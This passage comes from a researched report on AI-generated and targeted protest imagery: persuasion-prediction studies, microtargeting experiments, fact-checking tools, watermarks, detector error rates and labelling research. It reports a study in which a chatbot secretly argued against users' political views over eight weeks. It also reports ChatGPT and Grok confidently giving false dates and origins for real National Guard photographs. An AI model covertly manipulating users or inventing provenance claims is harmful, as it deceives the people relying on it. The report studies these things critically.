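Scores depended heavily on the message, averaging 8.19 for slowing down near pedestrians and 1.70 for doing squats. They also varied with the strategy. Pictures of unpleasant feelings the viewer could experience averaged 5.83, while pictures of the viewer looking bad to others averaged 3.73. People who already followed the advice gave higher scores than people who didn't (5.0 against 4.3). A flattering picture of a march might likewise score well among people who already support it, without persuading anyone.

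Kim and colleagues also report strong links with personality, including a correlation of 0.95 between agreeableness and scores for pictures of bad consequences. That figure can hardly describe individual people's scores, because a model given someone's personality traits could then have predicted those scores very well, and none of their models came close.

Their best model, a small language model trained on the ratings, predicted a viewer's score from a description of the picture and a profile of the viewer's values. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with the real scores, compared with 0.23 for a version without the profile. This means the predictions accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores with the profile and 5% without it. The profile reduced the typical error from about 3.8 points to 3.4, which is still very large on a scale of 0 to 10. The version without the profile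 was very slightly better at ranking the best pictures first.

Kim and colleagues then had models write descriptions of new pictures for particular viewers. They trained one model on the highest-scoring pictures, and its descriptions averaged 4.77, compared with 4.45 for GPT-4o. These scores came from the prediction model, not from people, and its predictions were only weakly related to human judgement. All the models had the viewer's profile, so the comparison doesn't show whether the profile helped. Some low-scoring descriptions failed because the model got the viewer's values wrong.

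Models have also had modest success in predicting how people judge political pictures. In *Decoding Visual Sentiment of Political Imagery*, Gasparyan and Sirotkina (2024) had Democrats and Republicans judge 816 pictures about immigration. They then trained models to predict whether each party would say a picture showed its subjects in a negative, neutral or positive light. Republicans' average judgement was negative for 212 pictures, compared with 32 for Democrats.

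The best model predicted the Democrats' judgement correctly for 83% of the test pictures and the Republicans' for 64%. But most pictures were judged neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have been right for about 86% of the whole collection for Democrats and 67% for Republicans. The models did better at predicting how dangerous Democrats thought the people in a picture looked, with 73% correct compared with about 60% for always answering "neutral".

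It is easier to predict which pictures appeal to people in general. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, tested whether four small AI models could identify persuasive pictures, using about 1,000 AI-generated pictures from the Korean dataset on which raters largely agreed. Before training, the models scored between 51% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The best training method raised this to between about 73% and 76%. The untrained models often rated a picture as persuasive just because it showed a relevant object, such as a coffee machine beside the message "Make coffee at home". Because the study used pictures that people agreed about, it left out most of the disagreement that tailoring would rely on.

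Larger models may do better than those in these experiments. But if a person's score depends partly on mood or on what they saw a minute earlier, no profile will contain that information.

### What a persuasiveness score can't show

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how people rated the pictures, not how people behaved afterwards. Someone who gives an anti-smoking picture 9 out of 10 may still smoke. People may also rate a picture highly because they find it beautiful, agree with it, or think it would persuade someone else.

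The picture with the higher average score may not change more behaviour, even if people who give high scores also tend to change their behaviour more. That link could exist because some people are more enthusiastic about everything. For example, picture A could average 7 and picture B 6, while B persuades more people to stop smoking.

Measuring attitudes before and after people see a picture, or comparing them with a control group, is more informative. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* drew on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that the relative effects of different messages were very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), however, describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's style affected people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. *Artificial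 intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) did find sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but nobody measured whether the scored pictures affected what people did.

### Making, delivering and learning

Producing the variants is the easiest part of tailoring, since current image generators can make many versions of a scene and campaigns already use AI in their advertising. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites an estimate by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, that campaigns and groups had spent nearly $80 million on broadcasting AI ads in the 2026 US election cycle. Everyone watching a channel sees the same ad, so this spending is evidence that campaigns and groups produce AI ads, but not that they tailor them to particular audiences.

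*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) cites research on European elections in which campaigns chose who would see their social media ads by age, sex, location or interest in an issue. Someone might be able to combine this targeting with automatically generated pictures and an accurate psychological profile to change each person's view of a protest, but this is conjecture.

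The last part, feedback, is harder to get in politics than in shopping. David Rand of MIT, who studies political persuasion, points out that a company can see whether someone bought its product and adjust its ads, but a campaign rarely learns how a voter's opinion changed. A campaign can easily count clicks, but people may click on a picture of a burning car because they are angry at the protesters, angry at the police or just curious.

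Campaigns can get better feedback from experiments. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns had tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. The paper found that it was hard to predict which ads would persuade people. Testing mostly helped campaigns with enough money to show the winning ads widely.

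That is roughly 800 people for each ad. A campaign would need about five times as many to measure the effect on each of five groups as precisely. Testing that many people may be practical for an election that is months away, but a protest can be over before the results arrive.

### Does tailoring persuade people better?

Tailoring can help only if different pictures work best for different groups. If a photograph of a crying child persuades every group better than a photograph of a crowd, a persuader should show everyone the photograph of the child.

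Political advertising usually has small effects, and they may not differ much between people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The effects were small regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. Tailoring ads to particular audiences may therefore gain less, although small differences can still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

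The best evidence in favour of tailoring comes from Tappin and colleagues' (2023) experiment with video ads. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes how they first tested ads about an immigration bill and a universal basic income on more than 23,000 people, then used the results to train a model that matched ads to viewers. Over 5,000 new people then saw either the ad picked by the model, the best ad from the first test, a random ad or no ad. For one policy, choosing the ad by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. The benefit was smaller for the other policy, and using more characteristics didn't increase it. Someone tailoring pictures might therefore gain as much from knowing a viewer's party as from having a detailed personality profile.

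Microtargeting, which means using personal data to tailor messages to individuals or narrow groups, did less well in an experiment with text. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write short political messages tailored to characteristics that people had reported about themselves. Compared with seeing no message, these messages moved opinion by an average of 4.83 percentage points, untailored messages by 6.20, and messages tailored to the wrong characteristics by 3.12.

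Even messages tailored with accurate information about the reader had no clear advantage over untailored ones. The difference between the two could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that tailoring made the messages worse. Using nine characteristics was no better than using one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have written for stereotypes of each group, or that the best arguments appealed to most people.

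The two experiments also tailored their messages differently. Tappin and colleagues chose among ads after testing which ones worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 tailored messages without such test results. This may explain why only one experiment found an advantage from tailoring. If so, a persuader would need test results more than a better image generator.

Other text experiments have had mixed results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no evidence that customised messages beat a single generic one. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a large study of chatbots in which personalising arguments had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or instructions. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that ads matched to people's personality worked slightly better across four studies, and estimates that matching would persuade an extra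 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But it counts people as persuaded if they rated an ad above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale, so the estimate has the same weakness as the Korean picture scores and doesn't show how many votes changed.

### How accurate must the profiles be?

A simple invented example shows why errors matter. Suppose the best single picture moves opinion by 2.0 points in the direction the persuader wants. A tailored picture moves it by 2.6 points if the profile is right and only 1.0 point if it is wrong. If 30% of the profiles are wrong, the average effect is:

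0.7 × 2.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 2.12 points

Perfect profiles would have added 0.6 points to the effect of the single picture, but these profiles add only 0.12, so the errors remove four fifths of the possible gain. If p is the share of correct profiles, the average effect of tailoring is 1.0 + 1.6p, which exceeds the single picture's 2.0 only when more than 62.5% of the profiles are correct.

| Share of profiles that are right | Average effect of tailored pictures | Difference from the best single picture |
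|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.64 | −0.36 |
| 59% | 1.94 | −0.06 |
| 62.5% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 70% | 2.12 | +0.12 |
| 72% | 2.15 | +0.15 |
| 100% | 2.60 | +0.60 |

The rows for 40%, 59% and 72% use the worst, average and best results from the Australian test of ad-buying platforms. With average accuracy, the persuader would have done slightly better by showing everyone the same picture. This is only an illustration, because reaching men aged 25 to 54 is a different task from sorting people by how they respond to pictures.

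Tailoring must also be worth its extra cost. An effect of 2.12 is 6% larger than an effect of 2.0, so if tailoring raises the cost of reaching each person by more than 6%, a persuader with a fixed budget would achieve more by using the single picture and reaching more people. Neumann and colleagues concluded that bought audiences were often not worth their price, except where the advertising space itself was expensive.

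The harm done by a wrong guess matters as much as how often it happens. If the wrong picture still moved opinion by 1.8 points, tailoring would beat the single picture whenever more than 25% of the profiles were correct. A persuader could therefore choose mild variants over risky ones that delight one group and put off another, though the mild ones might also gain less. But with the averages from Hackenburg and Margetts, no level of accuracy would make tailoring better, because even correctly tailored messages did worse than untailored ones.

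### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

All these calculations assume that people see the message. A field experiment with chatbots shows how much that assumption can matter, though it used text conversations, not pictures. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered US voters to use a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

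After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a specific proposal. The percentage-point estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

One reason for the gap is that 40% of the people in the secret persuasion group never encountered the message, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. This explains only part of the gap, since the estimated effect was still just 0.068 standard deviations after allowing for the people who missed the message. The chatbot's secret remarks about the policy were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.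 The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the secret remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey.

People can post a picture without waiting for a suitable turn in a conversation, so pictures may reach others more easily. But experiments that show people a picture and immediately ask for their opinion resemble the open conversation, so they may overstate everyday effects in the same way.

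People in the secret persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a separate experiment with 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Participants found campaign conversations less acceptable, and trusted the organisation behind them less, when a chatbot conducted them instead of a human. Neither experiment tested pictures, but a campaign might lose trust in a similar way if people caught it tailoring fake protest scenes.

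### Different versions of one event

Tailoring could be useful to a persuader even if each picture were no more convincing than a generic one. A group that wants to increase anger after a march could show homeowners a picture of marchers burning cars, with a caption saying the police did nothing, and show activists a picture of police beating peaceful marchers at the same junction. Anyone who saw both would have reason to doubt at least one, but few people would see both if the targeting worked as planned.

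Critics would also have less chance to respond. A post that millions of people can see may reach a resident who recognises the street, a marcher who was there or a fact-checker, but if only 5,000 sympathetic people see it, perhaps none of them will object. Epstein, Tyagi and Wang (2023), in *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages*, simulated Twitter feeds with 2,133 US voters to study messages that only one group receives, and warned that such messages might be difficult to detect. However, a single recipient can expose the message by posting a screenshot publicly.

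Sending each audience a different picture doesn't require AI. If suitable photographs of the march exist, the group could send real photographs of a clash to homeowners and of a peaceful crowd to activists.

Targeting can also change who acts instead of what people think. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* concludes that ads aimed at discouraging particular voters probably kept some of them from voting. Targeting might affect who joins a protest in a similar way. The German experiment on turnout estimates found opposite effects on left- and right-leaning supporters' willingness to protest. If pictures of crowds also affected supporters differently, an organiser would want to show them only to some supporters, even if the pictures changed nobody's opinion of the cause.

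The AI-generated protest scenes in the Maldita.es investigation and the two-language campaign in Moldova had some features of tailoring, but neither case shows someone sending different pictures of one protest to different groups. One account in the Maldita.es investigation supported both candidates in Chile's election, but it posted for anyone who came across its videos and did not separate the candidates' supporters. The campaign in Moldova used Russian as well as Romanian, which is the most basic form of tailoring and doesn't require a profile of anyone's personality or politics. To establish that different groups were sent different pictures, investigators would need to know who received each picture as well as who posted it, and they can't learn that from public posts alone.

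## Checking pictures, and real ones wrongly called fake

When somebody disputes a protest picture, the checker needs more than one test to find out whether a camera recorded the scene, whether anyone changed the picture afterwards, and whether the caption is true.

Full Fact's *France protests* (2026) found both AI-generated pictures and recycled footage from 2023 circulating during the French unrest of October 2026. A checker who tested only for AI would have missed the old footage.

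### Earlier copies

Checkers usually start with a reverse image search, using single frames if they are checking a video. If a copy was online before the event, the picture can't show that event. Finding no earlier copy proves much less, since search engines don't index private messages, many television archives or pictures posted an hour ago. Cropping or mirroring a picture can also hide a match.

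Searching for an altered picture may turn up the original. When The Intercept searched for the arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, it found two posts by Kristi Noem that gave checkers an unaltered version to compare with the White House's.

An AI-generated picture has no original, but a search can still find where it was first posted. Summers reports that France 24 found the first post of the picture of the robbed couple. Search results can also mislead. Full Fact's *Viral imagery of Pink Panther protester in France is AI-generated* (2026) found that the fakes reused old photographs of other protests, so someone who found one of those photographs might conclude that the Pink Panther picture was merely old rather than AI-generated.

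### Landmarks, weather and other cameras

Fact-checkers compare buildings, signs and street furniture with maps and reliable photographs of the supposed location. In the picture of the robbed couple, a bollard lying on the ground did not look like the ones normally found in Paris. The aerial picture of Paris on fire lacked the broad, lit avenues that are obvious in real night photographs.

Weather and shadows can rule out a date. At midday on 17 October, the sun in Paris is about 32 degrees above the horizon, so a person's shadow on level ground is about 1.6 times their height (1 / tan 32°). It is longer at every other time of day. A sunny picture in which the marchers' shadows are shorter than the marchers can't be a photograph from that day in Paris. Matching weather and shadows prove little, because many other days would match too.

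These checks work well on recycled images and often on generated ones. They fail on most altered pictures because the street, light and weather in them are real. They may also fail on a generated picture if it shows an ordinary street with nothing distinctive to compare, or a landmark that appears so often in training pictures that the model reproduces it accurately.

Checkers also look for mistakes in the picture itself. In the picture of the couple, two heads in the background merged, and two people standing together shared one pair of legs. Full Fact's *Video of Palestine and Jordan flags flying from top of Eiffel Tower* (2026) concluded from visual inconsistencies that someone had used AI to create or edit the footage. But better generators make fewer such mistakes, and heavy compression can make a real crowd look strange too.

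Other footage of the same moment is the best check on an altered picture, as the video by Levy Armstrong's husband showed. It can also expose a generated scene if cameras were covering the spot. At a small protest, or in the first hour of a large one, there may be no other footage.

### Provenance data and watermarks

Provenance data is attached to a file and records how the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. A company that uses the standard attaches a record to the picture and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the signed material.

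A picture's provenance record can include the tool used and the time, but it is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it. Most disputed pictures have been through several of these before a checker sees them.

Google's SynthID puts a watermark in the picture itself by changing pixels in ways that people can't see but software can detect. The watermark is more likely than a signed record to survive a screenshot, but it carries less information. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would add SynthID to its images alongside the C2PA record.

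The French cases show why this is useful. Lead Stories tested a copy of the couple's picture that WarMonitor3 had posted without the AI label. Google's checking site, which covers tools from Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and Kakao, found a SynthID watermark, and OpenAI's checker found that the picture was made with OpenAI's tools. The watermark was still there after people reposted the picture without its label. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) found the same kind of mark in another widely shared fake.

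A watermark shows that someone used a particular kind of tool, not that the scene is false. Full Fact described the Eiffel Tower picture as "made or edited", and OpenAI says its public checker looks for signs that its tools "processed" a file. If someone asks an AI editor to sharpen a real photograph of a fight, the result may carry a watermark even though the fight happened. Someone could do this on purpose to make a real photograph look fake, and anyone defending the photograph would then need the original file. The publisher of the picture of the couple settled the matter by telling the BBC that her team had made it with ChatGPT, without a reference image.

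A missing watermark is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, warns that a result of "not detected" does not show that a person made the picture. The mark may have degraded, or the picture may come from an older model or another company's tool. OpenAI's check of provenance data reports "detected" only for a valid record that names OpenAI as the issuer and includes AI generation, so a picture with another company's record gets "not detected".

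The table summarises what each method can do.

| Method | Recycled image | AI-altered image | AI-generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for earlier copies | Can prove the caption false | Can find the original | May find the first post, but no original |
| Landmarks and weather | Can rule out the place or date | Usually misses the change | Can expose mistakes in the setting |
| Other footage | Can show what really happened there | Can expose the change | Can expose an invented scene if cameras covered the spot |
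| Provenance data | May give the true date | May record the edit | May name the generator |
| Watermark | Usually nothing to find | May show that someone used AI, but not what changed | May show that someone used AI |

### Conflicting answers about the arrest photograph

The White House's picture of Levy Armstrong in tears shows how watermark checks can go wrong. The Intercept first ran it through Google's SynthID checker, which indicated that someone had manipulated it with Google's AI tools. Google then asked for further tests, which gave inconsistent results, and in one the checker classed the picture as authentic.

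A Google spokesperson said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy but did not answer repeated questions about it. Two days after publication, The Intercept revised the article and its headline to reflect the uncertainty.

The conflicting results left it unclear which tool the White House had used, but Noem's version, already public, showed that the picture had been altered. Without that version, a reader who saw only the last test might have believed that Levy Armstrong had cried. A missing watermark was also not enough to call the picture "authentic", because software that adds no watermark could have made the same edit.

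### Why most flagged pictures could be real

Many generated pictures have no watermark, so people also use AI detectors, which estimate from patterns in a picture whether a model made it. Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the pictures it flags if few of the pictures it checks are AI-generated.

Suppose 2% of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of real pictures. Out of 10,000 pictures, 200 are generated and the detector flags 190 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 real ones. The share of flagged pictures that are generated is therefore:

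190 / (190 + 490) = 0.279, or about 28%

Nearly three quarters of the flagged pictures are real, because real pictures outnumber generated ones by 49 to 1 and a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Catching every generated picture would raise the share of flagged pictures that are generated to only 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 80%.

The answer also depends on where the pictures come from:

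| Share of pictures that are AI-generated | Share of flagged pictures that are AI-generated |
|---|---|
| 2% | 28% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

A fact-checker who tests only suspicious-looking pictures may be closer to the bottom row, while a platform that scans every picture is probably closer to the top. The same flag is therefore good evidence for the fact-checker but poor evidence for the platform.

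A second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would also flag about 181 of the 190 generated pictures and 25 of the 490 real ones that the first detector flagged, so about 88% of the pictures flagged by both would be generated. In practice, both detectors may misclassify the same blurred or heavily compressed photograph, and then the second result adds little information.

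These figures hold only if the error rates stay the same. A detector that caught 95% of last year's generated pictures may catch a much smaller share of those from a new generator.

### How well people recognise AI pictures

People's ability to spot AI pictures varies a lot between studies, partly because of who takes part. In the first experiment in *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages*, most participants were young and highly educated, and they spotted AI pictures well. The second used quotas to recruit a more typical group of German speakers, who struggled when the pictures had no label. Results from students may therefore overstate how well the public can spot AI pictures.

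Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested whether brief training helps people tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. They recruited 1,200 people in the US and analysed the answers of 1,112. Each person judged ten AI-generated pictures and five real ones. People without training recognised 61.3% of the AI pictures and 84.0% of the real ones.

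The other participants first received one of five kinds of training:

| Training | AI pictures recognised | Real pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% |
| Written tips about common errors | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| The same tips with example pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| A game of finding the errors | 65.7% | 81.4% |
| Practice with right-or-wrong feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% |
| An explanation of how generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% |

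Only the two sets of tips made a statistically significant difference, and the set with examples produced a gain of 13 points. Two weeks later, no group did significantly better than the untrained one. The group that had seen the examples was still about five points ahead, so some of the benefit may have lasted, but the sample had shrunk to 764 people and the difference could be due to chance.

It is unclear whether training people to spot AI pictures makes them more sceptical of real ones. Geissler and colleagues conclude that it does not, but their test was inconclusive. People who saw the training examples recognised four percentage points fewer of the real pictures, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about nine points to a slight improvement. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which tips about AI pictures made people worse at recognising real ones.

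In a feed where 2% of pictures are AI-generated, about 7% of the pictures that an untrained person calls fake would be fake, because real pictures far outnumber fakes. The figures for people who had seen the examples give the same result, because these people caught more fakes but also rejected more real photographs. Two thirds of the pictures in the experiment were fake, and participants knew to expect fakes, so people using a real feed would probably be less suspicious. Even so, catching more fakes doesn't by itself make someone's suspicions more reliable.

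Confidence is a poor guide too, as its correlation with success at recognising AI pictures was only 0.12. The tips may also be out of date, since they told people to look for extra fingers and garbled text, and many of the test pictures came from old generators.

### The National Guard photographs

On 9 June 2025, two days after President Trump sent 2,000 National Guard troops to Los Angeles, the San Francisco Chronicle published photographs of soldiers sleeping close together on a bare floor. The paper did not name the photographer. It said the pictures came from Los Angeles and showed "what appear to be federal building basements or loading docks".

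California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two of them on X the same day. He wrote that Trump had sent the troops "without fuel, food, water or a place to sleep". Critics soon accused Newsom of using fake evidence. Some said the photographs were old, and others said AI had made them.

Dirks (2025), writing for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, traced the first accusation to an X user whose profile described her as an open-source intelligence journalist. She posted an answer from ChatGPT that dated the photographs to the US evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, with 19 August as the day they were taken and 22 August as the day they appeared on official defence channels. The post had 214,300 views in two days.

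Laura Loomer, a commentator close to Trump, wrote that Newsom had apparently used "an AI photo to smear President Trump". Her post had 341,000 views and 9,500 likes over the same period. The two accusations contradict each other, since a photograph taken in Kabul in 2021 would not be AI-generated, but anyone who wanted to dismiss the photographs could accept either.

When people then asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, it also wrongly placed the photographs in Afghanistan in 2021, so the two chatbots' answers seemed to confirm each other. The Hill reports that Grok later changed its answer and correctly attributed the photographs to the Chronicle.

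The chatbots' agreement was weak evidence. They could have made the same mistake because both were trained on widely published pictures of crowded soldiers and evacuees in Kabul, or Grok could have drawn on the posts already spreading on X. Nobody outside the companies can tell which. A language model can produce a plausible date without finding a source for it, so the exact dates in ChatGPT's answer did not show that it had searched. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher, told The Hill that Grok will "always" try to give an answer, "right or wrong".

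A link to the supposed 2021 publication would have proved the critics right. Dirks ran a reverse image search and found no copy from before 9 June 2025. That was consistent with the Chronicle's account but did not prove it, because an old photograph can stay offline for years. Dirks also used the AI detector Hive, which gave a 0.1% chance that either picture was AI-generated. This was evidence against Loomer's claim but was irrelevant to the claim about Kabul.

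CBS News found the strongest evidence by comparing the photographs with pictures that the US military's Northern Command had published and with videos on social media. Matching signs and pillars showed that the soldiers were in the loading dock of a federal building in Los Angeles. A Northern Command spokesperson then confirmed that the photograph was authentic.

The same spokesperson disputed part of Newsom's caption, saying that the soldiers were resting between missions, that it was too dangerous to move them to better accommodation, and that they had ready access to food and water. The photographs could show where the soldiers slept but not whether they had eaten. Critics could have challenged Newsom on that point without denying that the pictures were real.

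Some of the people who repeated the accusations were probably sincere. They had just seen videos from 2020 and 2024 passed off as new, so it was reasonable to be suspicious. Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told CBS News that people were turning to AI "as their primary source of fact checking". Linvill's impression, which was not based on measurement, was that people on both the right and the left had become more willing to call things fake or staged.

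### The liar's dividend

Calling a real picture old or fake is a false dismissal. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this gives people who want to deny evidence. As viewers learn how convincing fakes can be, a person caught on camera can more plausibly claim that the recording is fake. The Iranian state followed this strategy when it used AI pictures to cast doubt on the country's protests.

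President Emmanuel Macron's remarks about the French unrest are a less clear case. On 21 October 2026, he complained of AI-generated images of "scenes that never actually happened in France". ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) notes that he did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false. Such images did exist, including the one of the robbed couple, so his statement was accurate. But there was also plenty of genuine footage of looting and fires, and because he did not identify the fake images, viewers could apply his warning to any of that footage too.

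*Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a commentary, argues that officials who call pictures fake should name the clip, show how they checked it and correct themselves if they were wrong. It also accepts that Macron's vagueness does not prove he dismissed any real footage. Without a particular picture that he wrongly called fake, his claims aren't a case of the liar's dividend.

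Experiments suggest that the dividend exists but depends on the evidence. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians and invented responses in which the politicians falsely called the stories misinformation. Some denials stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents.

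Both kinds of denial increased support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, and worked better than an apology or silence. They largely failed when people had seen a video of it. The denials didn't reduce people's general trust in the media, so the experiments found no sign of the wider collapse of trust that some writers fear.

Calling a real video fake may work better now than when Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments. Current video generators didn't exist then, so it was less plausible to call a clear recording a deepfake. The experiments also compared only text and video, not photographs. A photograph of sleeping soldiers might be easier to deny than a video of them, because it has no voices or movement to tie it to a place and a day.

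## Labels, platform rules and laws

Checking a picture can take hours or days, and many people who saw it never see the result. A label appears beside the picture, so it can reach viewers while they are still forming an impression.

### How a picture was made and whether it misleads

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish between two aims. A process label tells viewers how someone made a picture, for example with AI. A harm label warns that the picture could mislead people. The two often give different results:

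| Picture | Process label | Harm label |
|---|---|---|
| An old photograph of a fire, shared as today's | Nothing to disclose, because a camera took it | Applies |
| An AI-generated march, shared as real | Applies | Applies |
| An AI illustration beside an accurate article | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| A real photograph of the only clash in a peaceful march, with a true caption | Nothing to disclose | Open to argument |

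A process label therefore misses recycled images and marks AI illustrations that deceive nobody, but software can apply it by reading a watermark or provenance data. For a harm label, someone has to find out what happened at the event and judge whether the picture misrepresents it.

### Effects on belief and sharing

Wittenberg and colleagues tested both kinds of label on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some people saw no label, and the others saw one of several labels below the picture. All participants said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claims.

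Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations. A label calling the picture manipulated reduced it by 0.27, and one saying that fact-checkers had found the picture false reduced it by 0.23. In the second experiment, belief fell by 0.34 standard deviations when the label said "AI-generated" and also warned that the picture could mislead. These effects are modest. If the standard deviation were one point on the five-point scale, the "AI-generated" label would have lowered the average answer by about a seventh of a point.

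In both experiments, the "AI-generated" label on its own had no detectable effect on what people said they would do with the post, including sharing it. The three labels that did not mention AI all made people less willing to share or like the post in the first experiment, but in the second, the effects on engagement were smaller and often not statistically significant. People share things for reasons other than believing them, such as amusement, so a label saying how an image was made may make a fake march less convincing without slowing its spread.

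All the pictures in these experiments were both AI-generated and misleading, so people who took "AI-generated" to mean "false" were always right. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) used posts that paired AI-generated or human-made pictures with true or false claims. They asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU whether each claim was true. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on all the AI pictures, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

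| Post | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|
| False claim with an AI picture | More correct |
| True claim with an AI picture | Fewer correct |
| False claim with a human-made picture | Fewer correct |
| True claim with a human-made picture | No clear change |

Labels on AI-generated pictures slightly improved people's ability to reject false claims, from 82.1% of the time without a label to 84.9% with one. But labelling these pictures also made false claims with human-made pictures more believable, apparently because people took the missing label as a sign that the claim could be trusted. False claims with human-made pictures matter most for protests because they include recycled images.

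To measure how well people told true claims from false ones overall, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a score called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that a person judged true, F is the share of false claims they judged true, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means that the person can't tell true claims from false ones. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a small drop that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). There was no sign of the improvement that lawmakers hope for. The posts avoided clearly partisan subjects, so the effect on pictures of a disputed protest could differ.

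Experiments differ on how far viewers confuse whether an image is AI-generated with whether it is true. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which tested political news posts on 11,044 people, labels reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them. *It Works When It Works* found that labels on political pictures helped people identify which ones were AI-generated but did not change how true the pictures seemed or whether people wanted to engage with them. It found only limited evidence that labels make unlabelled pictures seem more authentic.

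Labels can also reduce trust in the organisations that use them honestly. In experiments with fictional campaign groups, *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages* found that labelling AI images could make the message and the group less credible to people far from the political centre. A human rights group that uses AI to illustrate a beating no one photographed may therefore lose trust by labelling the image, while a group that hides its use of AI avoids that loss unless someone finds out.

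The result was different for text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-known policies. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people that AI had written them made no significant difference, although nearly all of them believed the label. This result shouldn't be applied to protest pictures, because a picture is evidence of a march only if a camera recorded it, whereas readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it.

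### What TikTok forbids

TikTok's rules combine both kinds of label with limits on what people may post. According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed in April, creators must label realistic scenes they made or significantly edited with AI. TikTok also bans AI content that misleads people about "a matter of public importance", even when it is labelled. Its examples include invented crises and videos that imitate a real news source, so the ban should cover the fake far-right marches with a reporter and a broadcaster's logo.

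TikTok is more lenient with authentic footage. An unedited video posted in a misleading context can stay on the platform, but TikTok keeps it out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommended videos. TikTok gives the example of a concert crowd falsely called a political protest. The rule would also apply to the footage of chanting Los Angeles football fans that someone passed off as a protest against ICE. But TikTok bans old footage of a crisis presented as recent if it endangers public safety or could cause panic.

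Two videos could therefore give a viewer the same false idea of a movement's size, yet TikTok would remove one and only limit the reach of the other. The effort needed to judge each case justifies this difference better than the harm done, since many wrong captions on authentic videos are honest mistakes. Limiting a video's reach may still have a large effect, because recommendations provide much of the audience on TikTok.

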